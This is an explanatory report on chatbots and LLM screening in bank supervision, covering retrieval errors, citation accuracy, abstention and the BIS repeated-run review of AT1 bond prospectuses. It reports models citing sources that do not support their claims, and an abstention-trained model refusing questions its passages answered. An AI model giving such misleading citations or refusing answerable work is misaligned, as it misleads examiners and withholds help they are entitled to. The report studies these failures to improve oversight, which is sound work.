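The bank and rules in this example are invented. In June 2026, an examiner is reviewing a small savings bank, which the examiner's office abbreviates as "SSB". On 30 September 2025, the bank's loans to one property developer equalled 22% of its capital. The examiner asks a chatbot, "Did an SSB's 22% exposure to one borrower on 30 September 2025 breach the limit?"

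Until the end of 2025, Article 40 of the rulebook limited a bank's exposure to one borrower to 20% of its capital. An amendment raised the limit to 25% from 1 January 2026. Article 43, which has not changed, sets a stricter limit of 15% for small savings banks. The correct answer is therefore that the limit was 15% and the bank breached it.

The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so its software has already split the rulebook into short passages. Articles 40 and 43 are in different passages, and the passage with Article 40 does not mention the exception. Splitting can also separate a rule from the heading that limits its scope, so a rule from a chapter on insurance groups may look as if it applies to banks.

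When the question arrives, the software searches for passages with a similar meaning. It uses a model that turns any text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between the question *q* and a passage *p* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Article 40 scores highly because it contains the words "exposure" and "borrower". The search misses Article 43 because its opening, "By way of derogation, institutions listed in Annex II shall apply 15%", has little in common with the question. The abbreviation SSB doesn't help, because in financial regulation it more often means a standard-setting body, such as the Basel Committee.

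Many tools then use another model to rank the retrieved passages. This step can favour the wrong version of a rule. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing their content. LLM-based rankers consistently moved the passages with later dates up the list. Ranking can also put a rule from the wrong jurisdiction first, for example if a regional regulation on cross-border banking groups has almost the same wording as the national rule.

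Finally, the model writes its answer: "No. A bank's exposure to one borrower may equal up to 25% of its capital (Article 40), so an exposure of 22% was within the limit." An examiner who clicks on the citation will find a real article, now in force, that sets a 25% limit. But that limit did not yet apply on the date in question, and it has never applied to small savings banks. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the general problem that an answer can be faithful to an outdated provision and still be wrong about the law on the relevant date.

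### Finding the version that applied

An authority can prevent the chatbot from relying on the wrong version of an article by keeping every version with the dates it took effect and expired. Before it searches, the chatbot takes the relevant date from the question and excludes versions that were not in force then.

A better similarity search would not achieve the same result, because successive versions of a rule are nearly identical. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The code's articles have had 5.7 versions on average, and one has had 94.

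*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) used a dated collection of French tax law to test models on 209 questions about the rule that applied on a particular date. To count as correct, an answer had to give both the right article and the right figure. Models working from memory got 3.0% right, and models that searched only the current text got 2.7%. When the search covered all versions of the law and took account of the date, the average rose to 98.3%.

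The two low scores are partly due to the study's design. Cymbler and colleagues dropped every question that any of the models could answer from memory, and the answers to nearly all the remaining questions no longer appeared in the current text. The 98.3% figure is more informative, but it probably overstates what an examiner would get, because in 84% of cases the question contained the article number, which makes the search much easier.

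Prior and colleagues set a harder test, with 312 questions on German law. One concerned an auditor whose negligence in March 2020 had cost a company €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the cap is now €1.5 million, so a model using current law would wrongly award the full amount. The table shows the share of answers that got full marks on questions that depended on a single provision. For the first two models, the law had changed after their training data ended, while for the other three, an older version of the law applied.

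| | Outcome: memory | Outcome: web search | Outcome: dated collection | Legal basis: memory | Legal basis: web search | Legal basis: dated collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 3% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 0% | 19% | 50% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 14% | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 6% | 53% | 63% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 4% | 9% | 42% |

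The dated collection gave the best results for every model. Web search was less reliable, and it did significantly worse on questions about older law, probably because search engines favour recent pages. The best models of late 2026 would no doubt score higher, but they would still need a source for the text of the older law.

Even with the dated collection, the models reached the right conclusion far more often than they identified the full legal basis for it. Many legal questions have a yes or no answer, so a model can be right by luck. The same could happen in the examiner's case. With a date filter, the chatbot would find the old version of Article 40 and answer that the bank had breached a 20% limit. It would be correct about the breach, but if the authority then told the bank to get below 20%, it would be asking for too little.

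Dated collections also take work to build. France publishes the full history of each article in a form that software can read. Germany has no official equivalent, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. A supervisor should have past versions of its own rules, but it may have to reconstruct the history of the laws behind them. The date filter can also use the wrong date when a question contains several, such as when the bank made a loan, when it reported the loan and when an inspector found it. Which date applies may be a legal question.

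### Finding the exception

The date filter does not help retrieve Article 43. One remedy is to split the rulebook by article instead of by length and store each article with its chapter heading, defined terms and cross-references. Prior and colleagues describe a research tool for surveying statutes, STARA, which prepares legal codes this way.

One of the authorities in Prenio's survey is adding acronym dictionaries and semantic ranking. The dictionary replaces "SSB" with "small savings bank" before the search, but it needs a way to handle abbreviations with several meanings. Semantic ranking compares the full question with each passage found and reorders the passages by how well they answer it. This could move Article 43 up the list, but only if the search had already found it. Another authority lets users filter by national or regional regulations, which prevents some mix-ups between jurisdictions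 if the user knows which set applies.

A knowledge graph deals with exceptions more directly. It stores each provision as a point and connects provisions with labelled links, such as "Article 43 is an exception to Article 40". When the search finds Article 40, the software follows the link and also gives the model Article 43. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) argues for this kind of structure because similarity search does not capture how a provision's meaning can depend on its chapter and on later amendments.

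The graph is reliable only if its links are accurate, and someone has to create and update them. One authority in Prenio's survey was still comparing the long-term computing cost with that of ordinary RAG. There is also less evidence that graphs work. Cymbler and colleagues note that an earlier graph system for legal questions was tried only in a case study of the Brazilian constitution, without a scored test.

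The German test suggests that giving a model the statute's structure helps. Prior and colleagues compared similarity search with a method in which the model chose articles from the statute's table of contents. On questions that involved several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the full legal basis 35% of the time with the table of contents and 20% with similarity search. The other two models also did better with the table of contents, though all the scores were low. A table of contents takes little effort to supply, since every rulebook already has one.

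### Does the cited source support the answer?

Models without a document collection still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when five models released that year were asked to supply references for biomedical passages, 35.3% of their responses were fabricated. A regulation chatbot can avoid most of these fabrications if its software accepts only citations to documents in its collection, although a citation to a real document can still be wrong.

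The best-known test of this problem is now mainly of historical interest. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three RAG tools for American lawyers, and to GPT-4 without access to documents, between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not select ones that the tools had failed. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

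By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%, according to the summary in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The two legal tools did better than GPT-4, but much worse than their advertising implied. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. In one case, Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid, citing the ruling in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

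Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A lawyer can expose an invented case in seconds by searching for its name, but has to read the Missouri ruling to discover that the court said the opposite. The percentages are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

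More recent studies, mostly in fields other than law, still find many unsupported citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wu and colleagues that about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three newer models on open questions in biomedical research. Of their 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it at all.

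If 15.9% of citations are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with five citations has a 58% chance of containing at least one wrong citation. A regulation chatbot should do better, because it searches a smaller collection for more definite answers. But citations that only partly support a statement are a particular risk with rules. For example, Article 40 partly supports a statement about the limit for small savings banks, because they are banks, but it doesn't include the exception for them.

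### When the chatbot should decline to answer

If the collection does not contain the answer, the chatbot should say so. Developers can train a model to do this, which is called abstention. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply "I don't know" to questions paired with passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. The model answers bank customers' questions and is in use at more than 40 financial institutions.

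They tried different shares of such examples, from 10% to 30% of the training data. With too few, the model gave unsupported answers, and above 26% it refused too many questions that it could have answered. They settled on 22%. (Their published sample counts give 18%.)

On a test of 258 questions from three institutions, FinRAG-12B declined to answer 12.0%, compared with 4.3% for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which it was built from, and 20.2% for GPT-4.1. Katerenchuk and colleagues present 12% as a good balance, but a model could refuse that share of questions and still choose the wrong ones. In a related experiment, a version trained in the same two stages declined 13.2% of the questions, or about 34. Only 56% of those refusals were correct, and the passages did answer the other 15 questions.

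An authority should therefore measure unnecessary refusals separately from unsupported answers, and also check the answers the chatbot does give. Magesh and colleagues found that Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, mostly because it searched a smaller collection. Nearly half of its complete answers still contained a hallucination.

The results for FinRAG-12B also show how hard it is to score citations. It scored 73.1 out of 100 for citation quality, compared with 70.8 for GPT-4.1 and 80.2 for the untrained Gemma model. Katerenchuk and colleagues explain that Gemma scored well because it cited many passages whether or not they were relevant. If so, a model can raise its score by adding irrelevant citations, which make its answers harder to check. The share of answers with a citation also indicates very little about accuracy. On a separate test with company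 filings, 97.3% of FinRAG-12B's answers had a citation, but the answers themselves scored only 0.284 out of 1.

The strongest result comes from a large American credit union, where the share of customer queries resolved without human help was 77.4% with an older model and 84.5% with FinRAG-12B. These figures can include queries that were answered wrongly, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for help. The same applies to an examiner.

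Letting the model abstain would not have prevented the wrong answer about the savings bank, because the passage with Article 40 appeared to answer the question.

### Automatic checks and their errors

The simplest automatic check uses ordinary software rather than a second model. The chatbot must quote the words it relies on, and the software searches for exactly those words in the cited article. This reliably catches invented quotations and altered figures, but it can't show whether the quotation is relevant or whether another article overrides it.

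Developers often use a second model to check relevance. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) gives detailed instructions for such a model. It checks whether each claim in the answer has a citation, then looks up the source and classifies the claim as directly stated there, inferable from the source, or unsupported. A regulation chatbot could withhold any sentence with an unsupported claim or mark it for the user.

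Such checkers also make errors. In OpenBioRQ, a second model that judged the same citations put the share of wrong papers at 10.6% instead of 15.9%. Prior and colleagues had a legal expert grade 192 answers that an AI judge had also graded. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 on whether the outcome was correct but only 0.55 on whether the answer cited the right provisions. The legal-basis scores in the table above are therefore less certain than the outcome scores, and AI checkers may be weakest at judging whether an answer cites the right provisions, which is what a regulation chatbot most needs checked.

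Models can do worse than guessing when asked whether a reference is genuine. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models a list of 100 references, half of them invalid, and allowed them to search online. Their average accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56% by flagging nearly everything as invalid. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. An authority should use a database lookup for this task instead.

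False alarms are a problem even for a much better checker. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 cited sentences, 50 of which lack support. A checker that misses 20% of the unsupported sentences will catch 40 and let ten through. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 supported sentences, it will raise 95 false alarms. About seven in ten flags will then be mistaken, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

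The checking model may also share the first model's blind spots. A model trained mostly on current law may accept an outdated or premature figure because it matches its training data. For this reason, Cymbler and colleagues used ordinary software instead of an AI judge to check article numbers and figures against the correct ones. This works for tests, where the right answers are known, but not for an examiner's new question.

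A checker that compares each sentence with its source would approve the answer about the savings bank, because Article 40 does set a limit of 25%. To catch the mistake, it would need the date and the type of bank, and would have to search for exceptions itself. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends that tests of legal retrieval fix the date, jurisdiction and scope in advance, rather than infer them from what a system retrieves. A live checker would also be more useful if these were fixed in advance.

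### Do citations remove the black box?

A citation does not show how the model reached its answer. In a 2026 study also summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Van Dort and Heuss traced what happens inside a RAG model. They found that whether the model cites a passage can be separated from whether it drew the statement from that passage. A model can take a figure from its training and cite a suitable article for it. In this sense, the claim in Prenio's survey is wrong.

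How the model reached its answer may not matter much to a supervisor. An authority has to give a bank a reason that will survive a challenge, and a correctly cited article provides one. With a citation, the examiner can often check an answer in a minute instead of searching the whole rulebook, but this is an advantage only if somebody does the checking.

Staff often don't check the sources. When the Federal Reserve's analysts were free to open the original documents, they did so for fewer than four questions in ten. If staff open the source a third of the time and notice 90% of the errors when they do, seven in ten wrong answers will still get through. Citations may even make checking less likely, because an answer with a reference looks already verified. According to GFTN, Susan Slocum, a former head of innovation at the Reserve Bank of Australia, warned at the Singapore session of automation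 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. The Reserve Bank of Australia's tests of three possible uses had also suggested that generative AI might not yet be reliable enough for every supervisory task.

Magesh and colleagues also point out that checking a citation means reading the source, judging its authority and comparing it with the claim. An examiner who did all of this with Article 40 could still miss the error, because the chatbot never found the passage that contradicts its answer.

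A chatbot could make such errors easier to notice by showing more than the cited text. It could display next to Article 40 when the current version took effect, which types of firm the article covers and which other articles modify it. The examiner would then see "1 January 2026" and a link to Article 43 beside the answer, even if they did not suspect that anything was missing.

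## Screening bank capital contracts by repeated runs: the BIS procedure of 2026

A citation helps an examiner check one answer, but the examiner has to repeat the question to see whether the tool would answer differently. Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) based a procedure for reviewing bank capital contracts on repeated questioning. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published their paper, *Supervisory screening with large language models*, in August as BIS Bulletin 134.

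The contracts are for Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which behave much like ordinary debt in good times but absorb losses when the bank is in difficulty. They have no repayment date, and the bank can cancel an interest payment (coupon) without defaulting or having to make it up later. If the bank's capital falls below a level set in the contract, or the authorities decide the bank is no longer viable, the bond loses value or turns into shares. Because of these features, banks may count AT1 bonds towards the capital they must hold. The supervisor has to check that the terms in each bond's prospectus meet the capital rules. An extra condition in one clause may not matter for years, until the bank gets into trouble and someone has to bear a loss of billions.

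### From two documents to a ranked list

An analyst gives the model a fixed prompt, the prospectus and the full set of rules that apply to the bond. The model is meant to read the rules and the prospectus in full rather than passages chosen by a search, which removes one way of missing an exception.

The *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, by Perez-Cruz and colleagues, gives a condensed version of the prompt, which restricts the model to these documents. The model must place each difference under one of four subjects: automatic triggers, the point of non-viability, coupons, and the order in which shareholders and bondholders bear losses. It also assigns each difference one of five types, copies the relevant clause word for word from both texts, and briefly explains how the difference would matter under stress. The examples in the table are simplified from real prospectuses.

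| Type | What the prospectus does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Adds a condition, so the rule applies in fewer cases | The rule covers any public support, the prospectus only support that improves the bank's capital |
| Expansion | Extends the rule to further claims or cases | The rule writes down the principal, the prospectus also writes down unpaid interest |
| Omission | Leaves out part of the rule | The prospectus keeps a one-month deadline but drops the duty to act without delay |
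| Ambiguity | Allows more than one reasonable reading | A write-down may occur "whether or not on a permanent basis" |
| Contradiction | Prescribes something incompatible with the rule | The prospectus makes shareholders bear losses first, the rule does not require it |

These labels describe how the texts differ and do not establish that the bank has broken a rule. Omitting "without delay", for instance, may have no practical effect if the law imposes that duty anyway. The prompt also forbids the model to drop findings because they seem minor, so the list is bound to include some harmless ones.

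The paired quotations are a useful safeguard in themselves. An expert can start from two short passages, and the exact-wording search described earlier would catch any invented quotation. Perez-Cruz and colleagues do not report running this search, but an authority could easily add it.

An LLM's random sampling can produce different answers from identical inputs, so the analyst runs the whole comparison five times, each time without access to the results of the other runs. The analyst then merges equivalent findings and ranks them by recurrence, the number of runs that produced each one.

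Perez-Cruz and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to apply the procedure to ten European global systemically important banks. The 50 runs returned 576 findings, which merged into 193 distinct ones.

| Number of runs in which the finding appeared | Distinct findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 34 |
| 5 | 45 |

The queue for expert review consisted of the 79 findings that appeared in at least four runs, about eight per bank. Roughly two thirds of these concerned automatic triggers or the point of non-viability, the provisions that determine when bondholders start to lose money. Omissions were the most common type in the European Union, expansions in the United Kingdom and narrowings in Switzerland. The Swiss result reflects only one bank's prospectus.

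The Bulletin does not explain who or what decided that two findings were equivalent and should be merged, though this decision can determine whether experts see a finding. Suppose three runs describe an added condition as a narrowing and two describe the same condition as an omission. If the analyst merges them, the finding has a recurrence of five and goes to the top of the queue. If not, it becomes two findings with recurrences of three and two, and experts see neither. The condensed prompt makes such splits more likely because it defines omissions to include matters that the prospectus addresses and the rules do not, so an added condition can count as either an omission or a narrowing.

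### Two contracts that ended in court

To see whether the procedure finds differences that matter, Perez-Cruz and colleagues tried it on two banks whose AT1 bonds had led to lawsuits.

Credit Suisse issued $2.5 billion of AT1 notes in June 2014. Article 29 of Switzerland's Capital Adequacy Ordinance required the terms of such bonds to allow a full write-off or conversion, at the latest before the bank received public support. The prospectus added the condition that the support had to improve the bank's capital adequacy, or be about to do so. Emergency loans give a bank cash without adding to its capital, so it was doubtful whether a rescue by loans would meet this condition. In all five runs, the model flagged the condition and classified it as a narrowing.

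In March 2023, Credit Suisse received extraordinary liquidity assistance. As part of the bank's takeover by UBS, the Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, ordered it to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a nominal value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. About 3,000 complainants appealed. The Federal Administrative Court revoked the order, according to its *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025). The court held that the contractual trigger for a write-off had not occurred, since the bank still met its capital requirements and the public measures had only provided liquidity. It also found that the order lacked a sufficient basis in Swiss law.

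CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025) shows that the dispute concerned the clause the model had flagged. According to this legal commentary, the court interpreted the bond like any other contract and disregarded its regulatory purpose. The ordinance's broader wording therefore did not help FINMA.

CDBF, however, criticises the ruling, arguing that Credit Suisse was suffering a loss of confidence that would eventually have reduced its capital, and that the bank could not have survived the weekend without a large injection of capital. Lawyers who agree that the two texts differ can therefore still disagree about the legal consequences. FINMA took the case to the Federal Supreme Court, as Swissinfo's *FINMA appeals decision on Credit Suisse AT1 bonds* reported, and it was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht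 stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

The other bank was India's Yes Bank, which issued AT1 bonds in 2013, 2016 and 2017. The 2013 prospectus required shareholders to bear losses before bondholders, as the rules then demanded. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) dropped that requirement in 2015, and the two later bonds followed the new rules. Perez-Cruz and colleagues compared all three prospectuses with the rules in force in 2020. The model flagged the 2013 clause as a contradiction in all five runs and did not report that contradiction for the later bonds.

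The 2013 bond complied with the rules when it was issued, so a check at that time should not have produced this finding. The contradiction arose when the rules changed without a matching change to the contract. A supervisor could look for similar contradictions by using the procedure to screen all outstanding bonds again after each amendment to the rules.

When Yes Bank failed in March 2020, its administrator wrote off the bank's 2016 and 2017 bonds, worth 84.15 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion), but not its 2013 bond. Until 2019, the 2013 bond had traded at similar yields to the others, despite its stronger protection. Van Wiggen (2026), in *The clause that only comes into play when things go wrong*, concludes that the market priced in the clause only once it was likely to be used. Supervisors therefore can't rely on investors to alert them to such differences early.

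On 15 October 2026, India's Supreme Court upheld a 2023 judgment that had cancelled the write-off, as Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court upholds quashing of Yes Bank's...*. The judgment by Datta (2026), in *Yes Bank Limited vs Axis Trustee Services Limited*, sets out the three issues raised by the appeals. The court decided to rule on the merits despite later developments. It held that the administrator could not write down the bonds without a specific provision in the bank's reconstruction scheme, and that the write-down had not complied with the RBI's rules or the bonds' own terms. The draft scheme had contained such a provision, but the government removed it from the final version. EconoTimes' *Supreme Court Leaves Yes Bank Bond Write-Down Reversal in Place* (2026) reports that Yes Bank and the RBI have both asked the court to review its decision.

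The Yes Bank test is weaker evidence than the Credit Suisse test that the procedure can anticipate disputes. In the Credit Suisse test, the flagged words were central to the dispute. The Yes Bank lawsuit was about the 2016 and 2017 bonds, and the main question was whether an official had acted within the scheme, the rules and the contracts. Comparing a prospectus with the rules could not have revealed that the government would delete a provision from a rescue plan. The Yes Bank test does show that the model can spot an old clause that no longer matches the rules.

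### Had the model already seen the answers?

Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds were among the most discussed in the world after March 2023. A model trained on later text could have learned that the public support clause was controversial, or could have looked it up online, and so might report the right finding without having compared the documents. A supervisor would learn little from such a success about how well the model can check a new prospectus, because nobody has yet written about the new prospectus's flaws.

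Perez-Cruz and colleagues therefore removed names, dates and other direct identifiers from the rules and the prospectuses before running the two tests. They left them in when screening the ten banks, as a supervisor would. But the wording of Article 29 is public, and the model may still identify a case from a distinctive clause. The prompt includes an instruction to set aside any case the model recognises, but the model may not follow it.

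The researchers also tested the model on texts edited to agree. In one version, they deleted the capital adequacy condition from the Credit Suisse prospectus. In the other, they left the prospectus intact and added the same condition to the ordinance. This time they kept the names in, to make it as easy as possible for the model to recall the dispute. If it still reported a narrowing, it would be relying on memory. The model no longer reported one in either version. The researchers edited the Yes Bank documents in the same two ways, and the model no longer reported a contradiction there either.

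Editing both the prospectus and the ordinance matters because, if only the prospectus had changed, the model could have passed by reacting to suspicious words such as "capital adequacy" wherever they appeared. When the condition was added to the ordinance, those words were still in the prospectus, and the model had to detect that the rule now contained them too.

The test rules out the possibility that the model is just repeating a known story regardless of the text. But training data about the Credit Suisse dispute may still make the model more likely to find a real difference in the public support clause. Such a model would pass the test because it would report no difference once the difference was gone. It might still overlook the same kind of clause in an unfamiliar contract, where that training data would not help.

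An authority could test for this by having its lawyers insert new differences into prospectuses that have never been in the news, then counting how many the model finds. This would also produce a sample larger than two.

The prompt also helps the model find the two known problems, because two of its four subjects closely match them. One is the non-viability trigger, including any "contractual conditions and qualifiers" on it, and the other is the order in which losses fall. Perez-Cruz and colleagues say that the subjects are categories for the output, not search instructions, but including them in the prompt still steers the model toward those problems. They do not say whether they settled on the wording before studying the two cases.

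It would also help to know how many other findings the model returned for Credit Suisse and Yes Bank. A recurrence of five puts a finding in the top group, but for the ten large banks that group contained 45 findings, an average of 4.5 per bank, with no ranking among them. An expert might have found the crucial clause within minutes, or only after checking several harmless ones.

### The arithmetic of recurrence

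Let *p* be the probability that a given finding appears in any one run. The runs are separate, so the probability that it appears in all five is *p*⁵. It can appear in exactly four in five ways, one for each run that might miss it, and each way has the probability *p*⁴(1 − *p*). The probability of reaching the queue is therefore

P(at least four of five) = 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.9, this is 5 × 0.6561 × 0.1 + 0.5905, or about 92%.

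| Chance of appearing in one run | At least one of five | At least four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 83% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 97% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 53% | 17% |
| 0.90 | almost 100% | 92% | 59% |
| 0.95 | almost 100% | 98% | 77% |

The threshold is good at removing chance findings. A finding that the model makes in 30% of runs would have a 30% chance of reaching an expert if the authority ran the comparison once, but has only a 3% chance after five runs.

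The BIS counts suggest that recurrence distinguishes stable findings, which the model returns in nearly every run, from unstable ones, which it returns only occasionally. If all 193 findings had been equally likely to appear, with the same average recurrence, about 12 would have appeared in all five runs and about 19 in only one. The actual numbers were 45 and 56.

However, the formula does not account for whether a finding is true. If the model misreads a cross-reference the same way in 95% of runs, the error has a 98% chance of reaching the queue, the same as a correct finding with the same *p*. A subtle but real problem that the model notices in half its runs has only a 19% chance, so the error can rank first while the real problem is left out.

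Agreement among five runs of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent reviewers. The runs are independent only in their random sampling. They share the same training, prompt and documents, and any error that comes from those will recur. Suppose five lawyers each misread a tenth of all clauses in the same way, but independently of one another. At least four of them would misread the same clause less than once in 2,000 clauses, so agreement among them would be strong evidence. If one model consistently misreads a tenth of all clauses, all five runs will agree on the misreading for one clause in ten.

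Five runs also give only a rough estimate of *p*. A finding that appears in all five could have a *p* as low as 0.55, since a finding with that *p* has a 5% chance of appearing every time. If the analyst repeated the exercise, such a finding would reach the queue only about a quarter of the time. The list will therefore probably change somewhat when an authority repeats its screening, even if the documents and the model are the same.

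### How consistent are models on financial tasks?

Several recent studies have measured how much repeated runs differ. They support running the comparison more than once, and some also show that agreement between runs can be misleading.

The most recent paper, *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), gave AI agents simulated market data and had them decide whether returns were predictable. Each model ran three times on each dataset. On 20 datasets with no real pattern, all three runs reached the same conclusion 80% of the time for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra. With a faint pattern, the figures were 85%, 70% and 70%. For an open model, Qwen3-32B, they were only 45% and 15%. Each dataset accounts for five percentage points, so the differences between the three leading models may be due to chance. Even so, two runs of any of them could easily have reached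 different conclusions.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found a similar problem when they had six models write code for a data analysis. They ran each combination of model, prompt and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) ten times, for 480 attempts in total. Results varied considerably even when all the settings were identical. Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times and looking at the spread of results, which is close to what the BIS procedure does.

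Average scores can make models look more consistent than they are. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of quantitative finance tasks, ran three models three times each and found that their average scores on questions and reasoning varied by less than half a percentage point. But two runs that both score 80% can disagree on up to 40% of the questions if they get different ones wrong. Stable averages are therefore reassuring for ranking models, but not for a supervisor reviewing one bank, who needs the individual answer to be stable.

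Stability also depends on the task. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had a model answer 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. Its answers to factual questions, such as which data the researchers had used, varied less than its explanations of the researchers' choices. When a model screens a capital contract, the clauses it quotes should therefore recur more reliably than its explanations of why a difference matters. If so, analysts should merge findings by their quotations rather than their explanations.

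A model can give the same wrong answer in every run. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) had models assess research papers ten times each. On one task, Llama 3.3-70B gave identical answers in all ten runs and was right 31% of the time. The study also tested majority voting, which takes the most common of the ten answers. Voting beat a single run in only 14 of 64 combinations of task, model and prompt, and the average gain was less than 0.3 percentage points.

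*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors. By its definition, the model must give the same wrong answer in 15 random samples and also when the software always picks the most likely next fragment of text. This is stricter than the BIS threshold of four runs out of five, so errors that meet the definition would pass the BIS threshold too.

A second model with different training could catch some of these errors. An authority could run the comparison three times with one supplier's model and three times with another's, then first review the findings that differ between the two. Matching findings could still be wrong, because both models may make the same errors.

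### Material findings and missed ones

Perez-Cruz and colleagues did not measure the two most important quantities, as they acknowledge. One is how often experts would consider a highly ranked finding material. The other is the miss rate, the share of material differences that never enter the queue. They recommend measuring both on pairs of documents that supervisory and legal experts have assessed independently, before any authority uses the procedure routinely.

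Without the first figure, nobody can say how much work the queue saves. According to the Bulletin, most differences between a prospectus and the rules are permissible, since prospectuses add detail and use the discretion the rules allow. The 79 findings could include 40 that deserve a letter to the bank, or only two. Supervisors should already have assessed the terms of these bonds once, and their files may help to narrow this down by showing which of the 79 differences they noticed and accepted.

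The miss rate is harder to measure because missed differences never enter the queue. The procedure found the known problem in both test cases, which is encouraging but, by the formula for error-free tests given earlier, compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%. The five runs on each case don't enlarge the sample, since they repeat the same two contracts. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the procedure would have to find 29 material differences out of 29.

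An invented example shows how the misses could arise. A prospectus has ten material differences. The model detects four of them in 95% of runs, three in half its runs, and the other three in none. On average, 4.5 of the ten reach the queue, a miss rate of about 55%. An expert who reads the queue sees four or five sound findings and may well conclude that the tool works.

Lowering the threshold would recover some of these. If experts looked at everything that appeared at least once, they would see 6.9 of the ten on average, and the miss rate would fall to 31%. The cost is a longer queue. For the ten European banks, the threshold determines the workload as follows:

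| Findings that experts review | Total | Average per bank |
|---|---|---|
| In all five runs | 45 | 4.5 |
| In at least four | 79 | 7.9 |
| In at least three | 106 | 10.6 |
| In at least two | 137 | 13.7 |
| In at least one | 193 | 19.3 |

For AT1 bonds, experts could reasonably read all 193 findings and use recurrence only to decide which to read first. Nineteen pairs of clauses per bank are not many to review when the contract may one day determine who loses billions. A strict threshold makes more sense when an authority must screen thousands of documents and each has less at stake.

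More runs would also turn up more findings. Alan Turing's method of estimating the unseen from items seen only once applies here too. Counted once per run, the 193 findings appeared 560 times in total, and 56 findings appeared only once. About one in ten findings in a sixth run would therefore be new, or roughly one per bank. But the three differences in the example that the model always misses will stay hidden however many runs are made. Somebody has to read at least a sample of prospectuses in full, without seeing the model's list, to learn what such differences look like and how common they are.

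For now, van Wiggen sees the procedure mainly as a way to manage scarce supervisory capacity. That is a sensible use if supervisors spend some of the time it saves reading what the model did not flag. The risk is that an authority comes to treat a small number of flags as evidence that a contract is sound. Perez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that the same method could help compare national laws with international standards on bank capital or money laundering. The miss rate would have to be measured again for each such use, because laws differ from standards in different ways than prospectuses differ from rules.

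### When the model changes

All the BIS results come from GPT-5.5 Pro, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Perez-Cruz and colleagues note that the prompt works with any leading LLM but that results will vary with the model's capabilities. They report no results from a second model, so the size of this variation is unknown.

Changing versions could greatly affect which clauses reach the queue. If a new version detects a certain clause in 70% of runs and the old one detected it in 90%, the clause's chance of reaching the queue falls from 92% to 53%. A finding that experts saw last year may therefore be missing this year, even though the prospectus, the rules and the prompt are unchanged. A new version can also pick up a clause that passed the previous screening, and the bank might then ask why its supervisor is objecting to it.

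Direct evidence on successive versions of one model is scarce, but comparisons between models show that consistency can differ widely. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) ran several models on financial tasks, 16 times under each set of conditions. At a temperature of zero, two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5:7B, gave perfectly consistent outputs, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time. On document retrieval tasks, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent 75% of the time and Mistral-Medium-2505 56%. Tasks that required writing database queries were less sensitive to the settings.

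*LLM Output Drift* rates the two small models highest for use in regulated finance. For an audit trail, it helps if the same input always gives the same output. But consistency is a poor reason to choose a model for finding problems in contracts, since a small model may overlook the same clause every time.

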